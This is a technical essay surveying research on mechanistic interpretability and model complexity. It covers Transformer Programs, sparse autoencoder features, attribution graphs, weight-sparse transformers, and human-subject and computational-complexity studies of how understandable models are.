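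The method can also start to work on a network late in training. For one network that was learning to copy strings, the search failed after 1,400 training steps, when the network got 99.9 per cent of short inputs and 81 per cent of the longest ones right. The search succeeded soon afterwards, when the network reached 100 per cent on short inputs and 99.1 per cent on the longest. The mechanism may have become simpler in between, but Huang and colleagues claim only that the network stopped relying on layer normalization.

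So a short program that passes the test is good evidence that the mechanism is simple. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that the mechanism is complicated, but that evidence gets stronger if other ways of simplifying the network also fail.

### Setting part of the answer by hand

Friedman and colleagues already had a short two-layer program for reversing strings that fits the restrictions of a Transformer Program, and they wanted to know why training didn't find it. They set some parts of a two-layer model by hand to match the short program, then trained the model to find the rest. The strings had up to 16 tokens, from a vocabulary of 16.

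The parts in question are the variables that each component reads and the predicates of the two attention heads. The weights inside the feed-forward component and the classifier always started at random. Friedman and colleagues ran each version three times and measured token accuracy:

| Parts left at random | Accuracy in three runs (%) |
|---|---|
| All of them | 23.2, 23.6, 24.1 |
| None | 99.9, 99.9, 80.8 |
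| Variables that the feed-forward component reads | 95.1, 94.1, 95.3 |
| First head's predicate | 99.1, 83.9, 78.2 |
| First head's variables | 35.5, 44.1, 41.8 |
| Second head's predicate | 37.9, 40.3, 18.5 |
| Second head's variables | 17.1, 13.7, 20.2 |

Trained from a fully random start, the model gets about a quarter of the tokens right. When every listed part is initially set by hand, it learns the subtraction it needs and reaches near-perfect accuracy in two of three runs. The model can therefore represent the short program, and training can complete it from a good starting point.

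Friedman and colleagues conclude that the attention heads are the hard part to learn, because the model fails if even one component of either head starts at random. The table mostly supports this, but one run reached 99.1 per cent even though the first head's predicate started at random. Even with a perfect start, one run ended at 80.8 per cent. Each version had only three runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

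The bottom row is the most surprising, because the model had everything set by hand except the second head's choice of variables, yet it did worse than a model with nothing set by hand. This is probably because the parts depend on each other. The first head finds the length, the feed-forward component uses it to work out which position to read, and the second head reads the token there. If the second head reads the wrong variables, the other two parts don't help even when they are correct. A small training step towards the short program may therefore not improve the model until several parts are right at once. Friedman and colleagues suggest that attention heads may be more likely to get stuck in local minima, which are settings that any small change makes worse.

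Training found a 713-line program for strings of up to eight tokens, but neither the task nor the restrictions require one that long. The length seems to come from training, which can more easily build a program from many partly useful features than from a few that work only together. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the randomly initialized two-layer models failed, and Friedman and colleagues didn't trace how the larger model succeeded.

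It also doesn't show whether there is a simpler program underneath the 713 lines. Friedman and colleagues' automatic shortening keeps any function that runs, even one that never changes an answer. Pruning like Huang and colleagues' would test this directly. If most of the functions could be replaced with constants without changing the answers, the program would be a complicated description of a simpler mechanism. If almost none could, the mechanism itself would probably be complicated.

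Gradient descent does sometimes find the short solution. Huang and colleagues trained ten ordinary transformers, each with two layers and one head per layer, to write out a string of different symbols in reverse. Eight generalized to longer strings and nine yielded short programs. Their task was easier in that the network didn't need to know the string's length. It wrote one symbol at a time and no symbol repeated, so it could find in the input the symbol it had just written and copy the one before it. But training still had to get two heads to work together, and it usually did. An ordinary head can attend a little to many positions and gradually sharpen its choice, whereas a head in a Transformer Program has to settle on definite choices by the end of training. These restrictions may therefore be part of the reason that training so often misses the short program.

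## Does the argument carry over to language models?

Developers train ordinary language models without the restrictions of a Transformer Program, so a reader first has to decide what the parts are. Individual neurons in the feed-forward layers are the obvious choice, but a single neuron is often active in several unrelated contexts. Researchers think this is partly due to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

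### Labels and functions

The most common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums. If $x_i$ is the vector at position *i*, the sum is

$$x_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j(x_i)\,d_j+\bar{x}_i$$

Each $d_j$ is a fixed vector called a feature. The number $f_j(x_i)$ is the feature's activation, or its strength at this position, and $\bar{x}_i$ is what the sum leaves out. Training keeps $\bar{x}_i$ small and most activations at zero, which is why the features are called sparse. One sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 24,576 features, but only a small share are active at any one position.

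These features differ from feature functions because the formula for $f_j$ doesn't tell a reader which words make the feature active. Its input, $x_i$, is a vector that all the earlier layers helped to produce. To find out which words matter, researchers collect the texts in which the feature is most active, and a person or a language model writes a label that fits them. The label is a guess about what the feature means. A reader of a Transformer Program also has to guess at meaning, but has readable code to work from, which these features lack.

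A guess about what a feature means can be wrong even when it fits the examples. For addition problems, researchers can compare a label with what the feature does on every possible input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. From example texts, they had thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", but it was actually active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the first fits 32 + 63. They expect such mistakes to be worse for features related to refusing requests, where nobody can list all the cases.

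### Rules for attention features

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to supply the missing functions. Three of the four researchers had also developed Transformer Programs. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small, then described each output feature in terms of the features that the head reads. The activation of an output feature at position *t* is

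$$g_t=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i\le t}\sum_j a_{t,i}\,f_j(x_i)\,v_j\Big)$$

Here $a_{t,i}$ is the attention that position *t* pays to position *i*, and $v_j$ is the amount by which input feature *j* raises or lowers the output feature. The function σ typically turns negative totals into zero. The attention also depends on features, because each pair has a score $s_{j,k}$ that increases or reduces it:

$$a_{t,i}\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{j,k}f_j(x_t)\,f_k(x_i)\,s_{j,k}\Big)$$

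A skip-gram rule arises when the current feature attends to an earlier feature that also raises the output feature. For example, one feature in the first layer is active at "then" when "If" appears earlier in the text, whatever comes between them.

An absence rule describes an exception. Another first-layer feature is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://". But "twitter" attracts more attention than "://" and contributes almost nothing to the feature. The published values of $v_j$ are 0.119 for "://" and −0.007 for "twitter". If both input features have an activation of 1 and "://" normally gets 80 per cent of the attention, it contributes 0.095. If "twitter" takes 60 per cent and leaves 20 per cent for "://", their combined contribution is about 0.020. A better description of the feature would be "the end of a web address that doesn't mention Twitter". People are unlikely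 to find the exception by reading the texts in which the feature is most active, because those texts don't contain it.

A counting rule bases its output on how often something occurs. For example, one feature tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times.

Friedman and colleagues tested the skip-gram rules on 100 random features from each head. A feature's description is a list of these rules, and it predicts that the feature is active if any rule matches. For each feature, they collected the texts that activated it most and an equal number of random texts in which it was inactive, then checked whether the rules could tell the two groups apart. The paper reports 100 texts of each kind in the main text and 150 in the appendix, but with either number, the splits it describes leave about 50 of each for the final test.

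There are about 600 million possible pairs of input features, so the method first narrows them down to 10,000 and then ranks those. Around 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, but the fit was worse in later layers, even with more rules. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the sparse features they started from may be part of the cause. Their method also assumes that the features which attract attention are the same ones that affect the output. That assumption can fail if, for example, an attention head finds the previous word by its position but copies information about its meaning.

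The test is also fairly easy to pass. Random texts seldom resemble the ones that activate a feature, so a rule that is too broad may still score well. For example, the test would rarely apply the web address rule to an address that mentions Twitter.

It isn't clear how common such exceptions are. The abstract reports them for "over a fourth" of first-layer features, and the introduction for over a third. The results section reports them for most features, which may refer to all layers together, since a chart in the appendix shows that exceptions become more common in higher layers. These are all rough estimates, because the researchers checked only the highest-scoring pair for each feature. Between 5 and 25 per cent of the texts that matched a rule also contained something that triggers its exception. When the researchers added up to four copies of such a word to the start of a text, the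 feature's activation fell further with each copy.

So a single part of a language model may be a long list. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and each head's sparse autoencoder had room for 2,048 features. At 100 rules per feature, a description of the heads would need more than 29 million rules. The number would be lower if we left out features that are never active, as some probably are, but it doesn't include the exceptions or the feed-forward layers. A reader can translate the first layer's rules directly into words, but the rules in later layers refer to features that need rules of their own.

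Some long lists of rules are easy to understand. One first-layer feature is active in texts about cars, and its rules pair words such as "vehicle" and "truck" with words such as "cruise" and "seat". The rules don't interact, so "driving" is a reasonable summary. But that summary is another label, and a reader who wants to know exactly when the feature is active still needs the list.

### A bag of heuristics

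If language models work by combining many small rules, a long list of those rules might be the correct explanation. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found evidence that four models combine many small rules: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number is a single token, and looked for the components that produce the answer.

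They used activation patching, which replaces one component's output with its output on a different problem. If the answer changes a lot, the component matters. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, and feed-forward layers in the second half of the model then produced the answer. When the researchers replaced all the other components' outputs with averages, the score for the right answer kept 96 per cent of the advantage it had in the full model.

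Within each of these feed-forward layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to get the answers right. Many of them follow a simple pattern. One neuron is most active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others depend on whether one of the numbers is even or falls within a certain range. Each neuron raises the score of the right answer, 158, only a little, but together they give it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". With an automatic test, they matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic.

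They then switched off the neurons for one type of heuristic at a time. Accuracy started at 95 per cent. It fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that the heuristic applies to, and by less on other problems. Other heuristics still supported the right answer, so accuracy didn't fall to zero. In another experiment, they chose which neurons to switch off for each problem, based on the heuristics that should apply to it. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero. Switching off the same number of other important neurons reduced accuracy much less.

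If the model also had a separate algorithm, such as adding column by column, it would probably get many answers right without these neurons. The Pythia experiment gave the same result at every training stage the researchers tested, so the heuristics don't seem to have replaced an earlier algorithm either. These models may have no program simpler than these heuristics.

Even so, a list of the heuristics isn't enough to predict which problems a model will get wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. A reader would have to add up the neurons' contributions to predict a mistake, as with the programs for ranking symbols.

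The bag of heuristics may not be the final explanation. Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of heuristic themselves, and they acknowledge that a model may divide up the problem differently. They also studied models that read "226" as a single token, which makes working digit by digit harder. *Circuit Tracing* discusses work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that a few regularly repeating patterns, such as a number's remainder when divided by 10, preserve much of a model's ability to add. These patterns could describe some of the same heuristics more compactly, but they don't cover everything, because some important features, such as one for sums beginning with 95, don't repeat regularly.

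*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) gives a similar explanation for a different task, comparing quantities with units of measurement. It defines a heuristic as a cue that helps to predict the model's answer without fully implementing the correct rule. It also warns that its methods do not uniquely identify the mechanism. A weighted combination of cues can predict a model's answers even if the model doesn't compute them that way, so experiments that switch off neurons are stronger evidence.

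### Connecting the heuristics

A bag has no order, but some of these heuristics must build on others. A neuron becomes active when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Suppose that a neuron receives two numbers separately and should be active only if they add up to 5. It would then have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But these two problems contain the same numbers, in the same places, as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4:

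$$h(1,4)+h(2,3)=h(1,3)+h(2,4)$$

Here *h* is the neuron's total input minus its threshold. If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the neuron is also active for a wrong sum. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that a model needs an intermediate step, such as features for particular pairs of last digits.

To find such steps, they trained a cross-layer transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder whose features stand in for a model's feed-forward layers. They then drew an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes include the active features, and its edges show how much each feature adds to or subtracts from another.

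The graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, has one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size. The first combines the 6 and the 9 to give a last digit of 5. The others put the sum near 92. Together they favour 95. Ameisen and colleagues write that the bag of heuristics has become a "Graph of Heuristics". When they suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that this explanation predicts from adding 6 and 6.

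*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study other types of prompt. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin", and the graph shows features for Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is a good example of what a reader can learn from parts and their connections, even in a commercial model.

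But a graph, unlike a Transformer Program, can leave out a lot of the model's computation. When transcoder features replaced the feed-forward layers of a small 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50 per cent of cases. The test included only prompts the model had got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement is probably higher on easier text. To reproduce the original output exactly, the researchers add error nodes, which make up the difference but have no explanation. In one prompt that asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why Claude 3.5 Haiku had refused.

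The graphs also take the attention pattern as given. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". The toy Transformer Program with two heads made this step clear. The rules for attention features address the same gap, but they cover one head at a time.

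The size of an attribution graph is a problem even for a single prompt. A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers remove the nodes and edges that influence the answer least. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20 per cent. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The table gives four versions of the graph for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. The completeness score is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that the graph accounts for.

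| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person could understand the 27-node graph, but it leaves out over 40 per cent of the input to the important nodes. The full computation behind even one prediction is too long to follow, so Lipton's distinction between a whole model and a single prediction helps less here than it did with a decision tree.

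Ameisen and colleagues write that it is "difficult to distill the mechanisms uncovered by our graphs into a succinct story". They usually group similar features by hand, which takes time and probably loses information. Lindsey and colleagues say that they got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

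A graph also applies only to its own prompt. The researchers calculated connections between features that hold for every prompt, but many of these have no effect in practice because they link features that are never active together. They generally found such connections hard to understand, although most became interpretable when they restricted the features to those that matter for addition.

Work from 2026 has made the graphs easier to annotate, but the graphs are still large. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group the features. The method produced useful annotations, but the test covered only 15 reference graphs from one model, and the grouping ignores each feature's position and the connections between features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits its graphs to the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs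 are hard to fit in memory.

### Models with fewer connections

Developers could instead train a language model to have fewer connections, so that its parts are easier to separate. This is a milder restriction than the one behind Transformer Programs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

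They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task when they fixed everything else at its average value. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code.

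The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The circuit is almost a small program, and a reader can see why it works.

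Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and a second head tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would sometimes close a long nested list with only one bracket, because a long list dilutes the average. The model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers could also make the model close an unnested list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment.

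The researchers predicted new mistakes from how the parts work together, which is stronger evidence of understanding than Lee and colleagues' explanation of a known mistake in a ranking program.

The simplified diagram of the bracket circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges. It leaves out 283 connections between the channels in the researchers' explanation and the rest of the model. The explanation also omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace this circuit without already knowing the task. They are more hopeful about the circuit for quotation marks, whose main components have 41 connections, of which the circuit uses 9. For study by hand, they chose circuits that looked simple, and each one took a researcher about a day.

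*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks at even smaller parts, individual weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models are interpretable, far more than in ordinary models. But a reader who can interpret a weight may still not know how the model uses it in a task, as with the functions of a Transformer Program.

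With the total number of weights held fixed, setting more of them to zero makes a model easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. They also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists both problems.

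For this reason, Gao and colleagues don't expect to train a leading language model in this way. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned connections that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other type. A second experiment, on when to output a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that a readable model can help explain part of an unreadable one, but they cover only two simple behaviours in a four-layer model.

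Even under optimistic assumptions, Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and think researchers may need automated tools to understand them. They also think such models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

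## How hard is the whole to grasp, for people and for computers?

A short list of parts can have far more combinations than anyone could check. Suppose a program decides between "location" and "organisation" using three features with eight possible values each. Each feature has a table showing how many points each value adds to location's lead. A reader can go through all three tables by reading 3 × 8 = 24 entries, but the features can take 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations of values, each with its own total.

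A fourth feature would add eight entries to the reading but multiply the number of combinations by eight. In general, *n* features with *k* values each have *nk* entries and $k^n$ combinations:

| Features | Entries to read | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 24 | 512 |
| 5 | 40 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 80 | 1,073,741,824 |

For some questions, addition makes it unnecessary to go through the combinations. To find the smallest lead that location can ever have, a reader can take the lowest entry from each table and add them up:

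$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\sum_i w_i(x_i)=\sum_i\min_{x_i}w_i(x_i)$$

Here $w_i(x_i)$ is the number of points for value $x_i$ of feature *i*. With three features, this means checking 24 entries instead of 512 totals. If the result is above zero, the program always answers "location", so the reader has learned a fact about the whole program from its parts.

This only works if the features are added together and each can take any value regardless of the others. The features of a Transformer Program all depend on the same input, so the three lowest entries may never occur together. Their sum is still a lower limit, so if it is positive, the answer never changes, but if it is negative, the combination may be one that no input produces.

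### Working through a model by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can calculate a model's output for one input. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a yes or a no) and a small neural network. The models had two to five inputs. For the regression and the network, a worksheet broke the calculation into single steps, such as multiplying an input by a weight.

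The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer. Participants could see their earlier calculations but didn't get a new worksheet. Someone who guessed would be right half the time on each question and a quarter of the time on both.

| Model | Right on the original input (%) | Right after the change (%) | Right on both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77 | 77 | 64 |
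| Logistic regression | 64 | 62 | 46 |
| Neural network | 60 | 54 | 36 |

Each step on the worksheet was simple arithmetic, yet four in ten people got the network's first answer wrong. After the change, the participants' accuracy was within the margin of error of chance. So even for a single input, people who can follow every step may not reach the right result. Some of the difference between models may come from how the researchers presented them, because the tree was a diagram and needed no multiplication. Slack and colleagues also suspect that some participants didn't understand the other two tasks.

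They also counted the operations a computer needs to run each model. In one tree, an input that went down five levels took 17 operations, and one that went down ten took 32. People took longer when a model needed more operations, but their accuracy clearly fell only for the trees. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than 100 operations. Only the neural networks in the study needed that many, so the cause could also be the type of model.

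By that standard, computing one letter of output from the 2023 program for reversing strings would be too much. The program has 24 attention heads, and each may have to compare a query with the keys at eight positions. That makes up to 192 comparisons, before adding up any class scores. The two counts use different units, so the comparison is rough, but a person working by hand would probably make a mistake.

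### The cost of intermediate results

The length of an explanation may matter less than how its pieces depend on each other. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote sets of rules by hand and varied them in three ways. The rules described which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check one, or say whether a change in the alien's circumstances would make a difference.

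The researchers recruited 900 people but analyzed data from only 367, mostly because they excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. The table shows the estimated extra time per question for people who answered correctly, with separate figures for the food and medicine versions.

| Change to the rules | Extra time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 and 1.2 |
| One more item in each rule's output | 1.6 and 2.4 |
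| One more newly defined concept | 5.9 and 6.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 and 1.9 |

New concepts had a clear effect in both versions, but the effect of repetition was small enough to be due to chance. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed.

A new concept is a combination of conditions that several rules use. The researchers either gave it a name on a separate line or wrote out the conditions wherever a rule needed them. People answered faster when the conditions were written out, by 8 seconds in the food version and 13 seconds in the medicine version. The researchers had expected names to help because they make the rules shorter.

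Programmers usually name anything they use more than once, but Lage and colleagues suggest that the extra lines for named concepts made the rules harder to scan. Each named concept also appeared only twice, so a name saved little reading. Names might help if the definitions were longer or used more often. Still, the result is a reason for concern about programs whose functions use each other's outputs. In the Dyck-2 program, for example, the value 13 is a newly defined concept, and the reader has to work out what it means and remember it.

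Mathematical formulas show a similar pattern. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020) reports an online survey based on Lipton's distinction between simulatability and decomposability. It received 334 responses, each with four questions of either kind. For simulatability, people had to estimate a formula's output for given inputs or choose its graph. For decomposability, they had to say how the formula behaves as one variable changes while the others stay fixed, such as whether its value is always defined.

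Virgolin and colleagues combined the answers to both kinds of question into one score, so their results don't show whether people can understand formulas part by part when they can't simulate them. They published the data, so someone else could separate the results. Even then, the decomposability questions wouldn't quite test whether people can read a part by itself, because answering them requires knowing how one variable affects the output of the whole formula.

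The combined score multiplies the share of correct answers by people's average confidence. Virgolin and colleagues fitted a simple model that predicts it, in per cent:

$$79.1-0.2\,\ell-0.5\,n_o-3.4\,n_{\text{nao}}-4.5\,n_{\text{naoc}}$$

The length ℓ counts every variable, constant and operation, and $n_o$ counts just the operations. The count $n_{\text{nao}}$ covers only operations outside basic arithmetic, such as sines and square roots, and $n_{\text{naoc}}$ counts how often one of these is applied directly to the result of another.

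For example, sin *x* + cos *x* has length 5 and three operations, two of which aren't basic arithmetic, so its predicted score is 69.8. The formula sin(cos *x*) has length 3 and two operations. If we count it as one composition, its score is 66.2. It scores lower despite being shorter because one function takes the other's output.

The exact weights are uncertain. Virgolin and colleagues fitted them to only 73 data points, and the model explained about half of the variation in scores it had not been fitted to. Still, composition added the most difficulty of any feature in this survey, and newly defined concepts added the most in the experiment with aliens.

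### Clear models and missed mistakes

Showing people the parts of a model can even make them worse at predicting what it will do. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. A model predicted the prices of New York flats by multiplying facts about each flat by fixed weights and adding up the results. One version used only the size and the number of bathrooms, while another used eight facts. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat and the same predicted prices, but only some people saw the weights.

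In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and then saw twelve more. Most of them guessed the model's prediction for each of the twelve, saw the actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves. A comparison group worked without a model.

People who saw the two-weight model were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight weights were worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. The researchers noticed this only when they went back over the data, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison. But the same thing happened in the second experiment, with 750 new people and lower prices.

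A sum of eight terms is about as decomposable as a model can be. The people who saw no weights had practised on ten flats and may have developed a feel for the model's predictions. Those who saw eight weights may have tried to do the sum in their heads, though the experiment didn't test this.

Seeing the model's weights also didn't help people notice a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms was priced $700,000 higher than the same flat with one bathroom. People who could see this weight were more likely to stay close to the inflated price than people who couldn't.

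The fourth experiment suggests why, because the difference between the two groups essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that the flat was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the strange number of bathrooms. In the third experiment, people estimated the prices themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments.

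The doctors who examined the pneumonia model did spot a serious fault, but they knew the subject well and were evaluating the model. These participants were members of the public trying to price a flat. Readable parts may be more useful for finding a model's faults than for making decisions with it.

Explanations sometimes help people predict a model's behaviour. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) collected over 2,100 responses from people who predicted a model's outputs, including on altered inputs. LIME, a method that approximates a model near one input with a simpler model, helped with data in tables. Explanations based on typical examples helped people predict how changing an input would affect the output, for both tables and text.

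The four studies with the most detail differ in what they asked people to understand:

| Study | People in the analysis | What they read | What the questions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2018 | About 3,800 | A sum with two or eight weights, or no weights | The whole model on one input, and its mistakes |
| Lage and colleagues, 2019 | 367 | Short sets of rules | The whole set on one input, and the effect of a change |
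| Slack and colleagues, 2019 | 930 | Trees, regressions and small networks | The whole model on one input, and the effect of a change |
| Virgolin and colleagues, 2020 | 334 responses | Formulas | The whole formula, and the effect of one variable |

None of these experiments used a program extracted from a transformer, and all of them predate the publication of Friedman and colleagues' method. The most direct test of the claim about feature functions would be to check that people understand every part of a program and then ask what they can work out about the whole. None of the experiments did this. Virgolin and colleagues came closest by asking questions such as whether a formula always has a defined value, which require people to work out a general fact about the formula rather than just a single output.

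### Measuring complexity without participants

Experiments with people are slow, so a quicker measure of complexity would be useful. The number of lines is a poor measure because the same program can be written in many lines or few. The operation count used by Slack and colleagues measures the work needed for one input but gives little information about how the model behaves on others.

In 2019, Christoph Molnar, Giuseppe Casalicchio and Bernd Bischl proposed three measures that depend on a model's behaviour, not its code: how many features the model uses, how strongly the features interact, and how complicated each feature's separate effect is. A curve that rises and falls several times, for example, is a more complicated effect than a straight line.

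Interaction strength is the measure most relevant to the gap between parts and whole. It is roughly the share of the variation in a model's output that the features' separate effects, added together, don't explain. The invented program used three yes-or-no features to label "Leeds" as a location or an organisation. Its interaction strength is zero if we measure location's lead over organisation, because that lead is a sum of the features' separate effects.

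The program no longer looks perfectly additive if we measure the final answer instead. Suppose that all eight combinations of the features are equally common, and that 1 stands for "location" and 0 for "organisation". The variance of the answer is then 15/64. The separate effects of the three features contribute 1/64, 1/64 and 9/64. The remaining 4/64 comes from interactions, so the interaction strength is 4/15, or about 27 per cent.

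The measure also depends on what counts as an input. The class scores of a Transformer Program have no interactions between features, but a feature can depend on several tokens at once, so the interaction between tokens could be strong. A low score would therefore be informative only if reported with the inputs and outputs used to measure it.

### Which questions are hard for a computer?

A person who can't check all the combinations might use a computer. Whether the computer can finish depends on how the number of steps grows with the size of the model. For a model with $n = 50$ yes-or-no inputs, a method that takes $n^2$ steps needs 2,500, while one that tries every combination needs $2^{50}$, or about a million billion.

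Computer scientists call a question tractable if some method always answers it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Otherwise, the question is intractable. For most of the questions below, researchers have proved that a fast method would also solve a large family of famous problems quickly. No one has ever found a fast method for those problems, and most researchers think none exists, but nobody has proved that a fast method for the questions below is impossible.

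One such question is which facts about an input are enough to fix the answer, whatever the other facts are. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, give the example of a journal editor who uses a model to reject papers. The editor might say that the model rejected a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that nothing else matters. Those two facts are called a sufficient reason.

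The invented program gives "at Leeds on Saturday" a lead of 4 points for location. This is how far the lead would fall if each fact changed:

| Fact about the input | Points lost if it changes |
|---|---|
| No verb such as "beat" comes next | 5 |
| A preposition comes before the name | 3 |
| The name is on the list of cities | 2 |

The answer stays the same as long as changes to the facts left free can remove fewer than 4 points in total. The verb alone could remove 5, so a sufficient reason must include the fact that no such verb follows. Changing the other two facts could remove 3 + 2 = 5 points, so the reason must also include at least one of them. The smallest sufficient reasons therefore contain two facts.

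Finding them took only a list in order of size. One keeps the most damaging facts until the rest can't change the answer. The same method works for a sum with a thousand features, and Barceló and colleagues proved that it always gives the smallest sufficient reason for a perceptron, which is a single weighted sum with a threshold. They then compared perceptrons with decision trees and neural networks, all with yes-or-no inputs:

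| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts fix the answer? | Tractable | Tractable | Intractable |
| What is the smallest set of facts that does? | Intractable | Tractable | Intractable |
| What is the smallest change that alters the answer? | Tractable | Tractable | Intractable |
| If some facts are fixed, how many inputs get a "yes"? | Tractable | Intractable | Intractable |

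These results partly support the common belief that trees and sums are more interpretable than neural networks. But they don't clearly rank trees against sums, and some questions are hard to answer for either. Anyone can follow a decision tree from top to bottom for one input, yet finding the smallest sufficient reason is intractable even for a single tree.

Barceló and colleagues also found some evidence that deeper networks are harder to interpret. Under further assumptions, including a limit on the number of digits in the weights, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. More layers allow longer chains of functions that use each other's outputs, but the proof is about neural networks, not readable programs.

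Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, asked the same questions about sums in which each part can be any function of its own input. If each input has only a small, fixed number of possible values, the first three questions in the table are tractable. This holds even if every part is a neural network, because a computer can run each part on each possible value and record the results, the same shortcut as reading 24 entries instead of 512 totals.

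Two questions remain intractable. The first is how many inputs get a certain answer, although this becomes manageable if the weights have limited precision. The second is whether a feature ever affects the answer. A feature that moves the lead by 1 point matters only if the other features can bring the lead to within a point of the threshold, and the computer may have to search for a combination that puts the lead in that very narrow range.

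The advantage of a sum also shrinks if the inputs can take any value in a large or continuous range. In that case, even the first three questions become intractable if the parts are neural networks or collections of decision trees.

A sufficient reason explains one decision, but whether a feature ever matters depends on the whole model. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) uses the same kind of analysis to compare these two levels, on the grounds that the relation between them isn't always clear.

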